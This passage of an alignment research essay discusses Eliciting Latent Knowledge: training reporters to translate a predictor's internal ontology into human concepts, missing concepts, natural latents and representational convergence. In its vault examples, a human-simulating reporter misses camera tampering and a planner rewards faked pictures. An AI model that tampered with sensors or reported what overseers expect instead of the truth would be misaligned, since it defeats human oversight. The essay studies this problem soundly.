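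Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a reporter, an added part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply reliable training answers only for cases simple enough for them to follow, and two different kinds of reporter would get all of those cases right. A direct translator finds the variables that correspond to the diamond's location and reads off the answer. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, for instance, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video, so it gives the wrong answer whenever a plan would fool that person.

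Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for a special case of this problem, in which the predictor reasons with a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one. The main challenge is then to find the correspondence. One idea for favouring the direct translator is to penalise complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a translator needs only something like a dictionary. Christiano and colleagues reject this as a full solution because the dictionary could become more complicated than the human model if the predictor's own model is large enough.

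### One translation for each context

With a single ontology, the reporter needs one function φ from the system's internal state z to the answer. If the ontology depends on the context c, it needs a family of functions:

answer = φ_c(z)

It also needs a way to tell which context it is in. All this makes the penalty on complexity less useful, because the human simulator stays the same size however many ontologies the predictor uses. Suppose the simulator takes 1,000 lines of code and each translation takes 50. The penalty favours a single translation over the simulator, but 30 unrelated translations take 1,500 lines, so the penalty then favours the simulator.

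Getting reliable answers for training is even harder. If the predictor keeps one ontology, engineers can fit a translation to simple burglaries and hope it works for sophisticated ones. If a sophisticated burglary leads the predictor to form different variables, that translation may fail, as the factuality direction did after the conversation about chakras. People cannot label the examples needed to fit a new translation.

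Even within one context, several translations may fit equally well. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives an example in which a translator pairs the Latin "unum" with "zero" and "nulla" with "one". Every inference remains valid, although both words are mistranslated. Labelled examples can rule this out, but someone has to provide them for every member of the family.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic predictor "may have different kinds of models for different situations". They start with a single probabilistic model because any full solution should at least work there. This is reasonable, but it leaves the family of translations outside their analysis.

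### When the concept is missing

In the cases so far, the right translation existed but was hard to find. A simplified vault example shows that it may not exist. The diamond is either there or gone, and the camera is either intact or tampered with. Once someone has tampered with the camera, it always shows a diamond.

| Diamond | Camera | Picture | State of a scrambled model | State of a camera-only model |
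|---|---|---|---|---|
| there | intact | diamond | x = 1, y = 0 | A |
| gone | intact | no diamond | x = 0, y = 0 | B |
| there | tampered with | diamond | x = 0, y = 1 | A |
| gone | tampered with | diamond | x = 1, y = 1 | A |

In the scrambled model, the diamond is there exactly when x and y differ. Neither x nor y alone shows whether it is there, and no linear probe can separate the two cases, but a translator that can learn this rule will be right in every row.

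The camera-only model keeps only what the camera will show, so it merges three of the four states into A. The diamond is there in two of them and gone in the third. A translator that receives A must give the same answer each time, so it will sometimes be wrong. More training data or a more powerful probe would not help, because the model's state does not determine whether the diamond is there. If the four states are equally likely, the best answer a translator can give for A is a two-thirds probability that the diamond is there.

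Averaging utilities as de Blanc does would give A a utility of 2/3 and B a utility of 0. An agent planning with those utilities would value a faked picture as highly as a well-guarded diamond, and would choose whichever was easier to bring about.

Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor must represent tampering if it correctly predicts the faked picture. That is a good point, but the predictor could represent the tampering without representing what happens to the diamond afterwards. It might have three states: intact with a diamond, intact without one, and tampered with. A reporter could then answer "yes" only in the first state. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to the vault problem, requires this kind of caution from a safe reporter, which may wrongly answer "no" but never "yes". With the camera-only model, the only safe reporter never answers "yes",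 so it is useless.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that could help distinguish a hidden concept from a missing one. Reporters get a reward for telling apart pairs of worlds that look the same on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A reporter for the scrambled model could learn to do this, but no reporter limited to A and B could.

Training can favour a merged model. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, considers a language model that groups states of the world together and predicts the next token from the group. The lowest loss it can reach is

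loss = unavoidable uncertainty + disagreement within groups

The second term is zero exactly when no training context distinguishes between states in the same group. The simplest grouping that achieves this puts two states together whenever no training context distinguishes them, much as the corridor robot could ignore the lamp when it was rewarded only for unlocking the door.

If every training text describes the camera's picture, merging three of the vault's states doesn't increase the loss. Suppose 1% of the texts instead report what an inspector finds on opening the vault. In the merged states, the inspector finds the diamond two times out of three, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. These states make up three quarters of cases, so merging them adds 0.01 × 0.75 × 0.92 ≈ 0.007 bits to the average loss. To avoid this increase, a model must distinguish three groups: diamond there, gone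 with the camera intact, and gone with the camera tampered with. "The diamond is there" is then a function of the model's state.

But 0.007 bits is a weak incentive, and Dalla Riva predicts that pressure for simplicity will remove the distinctions that help least. The theorem describes the best possible encoding, which training may not find, and the experiments used only small models. The theorem also implies that a prompt cannot restore a distinction that a network with fixed weights does not make. If engineers adapt the weights to each task, the encoding changes and the theorem no longer applies.

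### Natural latents

The best argument against worrying about missing concepts is that the things people care about usually leave traces in more than one place. In the vault, the inspector can see the diamond and a scale under its stand can weigh it. Wentworth and Lorell prove conditions under which such traces guarantee a translation. A latent variable Λ is natural over two observations, X₁ and X₂, if X₁ and X₂ carry no further information about each other once you know Λ (mediation), and either one alone reveals Λ (redundancy). The temperature of a gas meets the same two conditions.

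Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable satisfying mediation. By the theorem, Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is also redundant. Any information that X₁ carries about X₂ must pass through Bob's variable. If Alice's variable can be recovered from either observation alone, it is part of that information, so Bob's variable must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, so Alice has a guarantee only if she could recover hers from either one.

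The presence of the diamond is a natural latent over the inspector's report and the reading on the scale, because each reveals it and they have nothing else in common. Any system that predicts both and can explain the link between them must therefore represent, in some form, whether the diamond is there. The camera-only model predicts neither, so this requirement does not apply to it. On this view, a system lacks human concepts when it has too little to predict, and systems with broader tasks should be easier to translate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls natural latents "a first answer" to the question of whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours cannot express.

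The theorem also holds approximately. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂, then Bob's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips. Both batches usually have the same majority side, and seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. So, by the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

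Averages like these can hide rare disasters. Suppose the diamond is equally likely to be there or gone, someone tampers with the camera 1% of the time, and the two observations are the camera's picture and the reading on the scale. The scale shows for certain whether the diamond is there, and the picture leaves an average of only 0.04 bits of uncertainty about it. The diamond's presence is therefore very nearly natural, and the theorem limits the loss in translation to about 0.08 bits. Bob can stay within that limit by using the picture itself as his latent variable. He will then be wrong in only one case out of 200, when the diamond is gone and the picture is fake, but the reporter is supposed to catch that case.

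### Do different models converge?

Wentworth and Lorell cite work by Minyoung Huh and colleagues as a sign that neural networks converge on common representations. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks become more alike as they become more capable because they approach a shared statistical model of reality. To test it, they compared vision models with language models on captioned images. For each image, they found its nearest neighbours in the vision model and counted how many of those neighbours' captions were also among the nearest neighbours of the image's own caption in the language model. With ten neighbours and 1,000 image-caption pairs, unrelated models would overlap by about 1%. Huh and colleagues reported that the overlap grew as models improved.

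Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity also increase by chance in larger models. This happens because wider networks have more dimensions to match on, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers to compare, of which researchers often report only the best match. They estimated the effect of chance by shuffling how items were paired across models. After this correction, the increase with size largely disappeared from measures that compare representations as a whole, but models still agreed on which items are neighbours.

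That correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting the best match over all layers can remove a trend. For the LLaMA-1 models, it turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When the researchers chose the layers in advance, the trend with language-model size kept its sign, so they consider overall convergence an open question. They also examine *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which argues that models share a larger structure of relations even where distances differ. It measures this with trees that link all the items by short connections. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to the evidence about neighbours.

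Opinions about the evidence as a whole differ just as much. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls it "already overwhelming" but says nobody agrees on what the models are converging to. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had a similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, which suggests that much of the resemblance comes from their shared design. The trained models were similar mostly in how they process input, and not in how they reason.

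*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about world models. The researchers trained predictors for five simulated environments using features from different image encoders. Predictors built on three families of transformer encoders became more alike as they learned to predict the same events. For several pairs, the researchers could join layers from one predictor to layers from another with a small adapter and lose little planning ability. A predictor built on ResNet, an older type of network, stayed different throughout. It also planned worst in four of the five environments, so it could have stayed different because of its design or its weaker performance.

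These results make it more plausible that a translation found in one model will help with another. They are much weaker evidence about one model across several tasks, because the comparisons do not change the model's task. Two language models could both represent the same days as neighbours in the normal week, and both rearrange them when a prompt redefines the week. The essay *an ontology of representations limits of universality* adds that current systems may converge only because they learn about the same human-scale world through human instruments and theories. Systems that go beyond that material might not stay so similar.

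### Categories made for a goal

Natural latents depend on properties that occur together in the world, and ad hoc categories, by Barsalou's definition, do not follow those correlations. For example, a dog and a stereo both belong to the category of things to take from a burning house. Examining either one would not reveal the category, so it fails the redundancy condition. There is also no correlation between the dog and the stereo for the category to explain.

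*Abstractions are not Natural* presents a similar case in a thought experiment with two artificial agents. Each controls a cursor on a 6 × 6 grid whose squares start out black or white at random, and can flip the colour of the square it is on. One agent scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. Both have to use short programs, so they cannot list what to do for every square. The essay predicts that the first will form the category "top half" and the second "rim", although they see the same world in the same way. The prediction is hard to fault, because no square's colour in the starting grid carries information about any other's, so the categories can only come from the scores.

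A defender replies in the comments that a failure to converge across different goals would count against natural abstractions only if the agents had fairly general capabilities. On this view, each environment has a definite set of natural abstractions. A narrow agent uses a few of them, while a very general one must be able to use nearly all, perhaps learning some as it goes. Task-specific ontologies would then mostly be selections from one set, which people would need to translate only once. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes a related idea, the multitask hypothesis, under which fewer representations are adequate for a model that must handle more tasks.

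Even on the small grid, this reply is partly right. Both agents have to move the cursor, so both need its position, and "top half" and "rim" are easy to compute from that. Someone who found how either agent represents position could translate both categories. But there are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, ways to choose a set of squares, and knowing how an agent represents position does not reveal which set it is using. In the fire, someone might have natural concepts of value, weight and being alive, yet combine them into a category that depends on how many minutes are left. Translating only the natural concepts could give a correct description of each object without explaining why the person picked up the blanket.

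### What can still be translated

If task ontologies select or rearrange elements of a common base, engineers can translate that base into human concepts. The finding that many neurons have one main function offers some hope of this. People could then define a goal once, using concepts such as "a person is in the room", and apply it in every task. This fails if the base lacks the concept, as in the camera-only vault. The base may also be very far from human concepts. Christiano and colleagues imagine counting the people in a room using a model made of molecules, atoms or fields, with each further layer complicating the translation.

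A system may also have a human concept but not use it when planning. A household robot might represent a person in its base but treat that person only as an obstacle when planning its escape from a fire. A goal about people would then affect the plan only if the designers made the robot evaluate plans in terms of the base. Doing so for every plan would lose much of the efficiency of a simplified ontology.

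Another option is to study the process that generates the ontologies. Value-guided construal predicts fairly well which obstacles people solving a maze will leave out of their mental representation of it. With a similar theory of the robot, engineers could predict that it will stop representing people who are not in its way. They could then change the training so that any ontology the robot forms has to distinguish a room with a person from one without. In the vault case, they would ask about the inspector's findings more often during training. Dalla Riva's analysis suggests that further training on a second set of tasks can recover distinctions that predicting text supports only weakly. This approach uses the human goal to limit which ontologies the system can form, so people have to name the distinctions they care about in advance. Nobody yet has a theory like value-guided construal for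 a large neural network.

People may find it hard to name the distinctions that matter to them. *implications of automated ontology identification* discusses a surgical robot that turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog seems healthy but starves because it cannot digest any food on Earth. An owner who had never heard of left-handed and right-handed molecules would not have thought to ask about them. Mirroring a diamond would be harmless, so a system would need to know what people value in dogs and diamonds to apply "healthy" and "safe" correctly in such cases. A commenter suggests letting the reporter answer "ambiguous" and having the planner stick to clear cases. That seems workable for a vault, where many plans leave the diamond clearly in place. It would be more restrictive for a system that keeps forming new categories, since each one can create new borderline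 cases.

Designers could also require the system to write down its ontology. Arbital suggests restricting an agent to models in a rich causal language, where "diamond" might be category 803,844 in a list that people know how to search. Systems that write their models as programs come close to this. A goal could refer to a named variable, and someone could check its definition whenever the program changed.

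The drawback for now is that AI systems often fail to write a correct model. *Unsatz* (2026) tested nine language models on 80 unfamiliar simulated worlds. GPT-6 Astra solved 48, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the others solved between 17 and 24. Having the right variables was not enough, since 55 of 72 attempts failed even when four agents received recordings of every hidden state in 18 of the worlds. A system allowed to act only on correct written models therefore could not act in many unfamiliar situations. Some of the work does carry over between related worlds, though. Agents that already had a correct program for a related world solved the new one in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one.

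A named variable can also fail to match the human concept it is named after. A program for the vault could set a variable called "diamond_present" to true whenever the camera shows a diamond. A goal defined over that variable would reward tampering with the camera, just as the camera-only model does, but a person reading the program could find the faulty line and change it.
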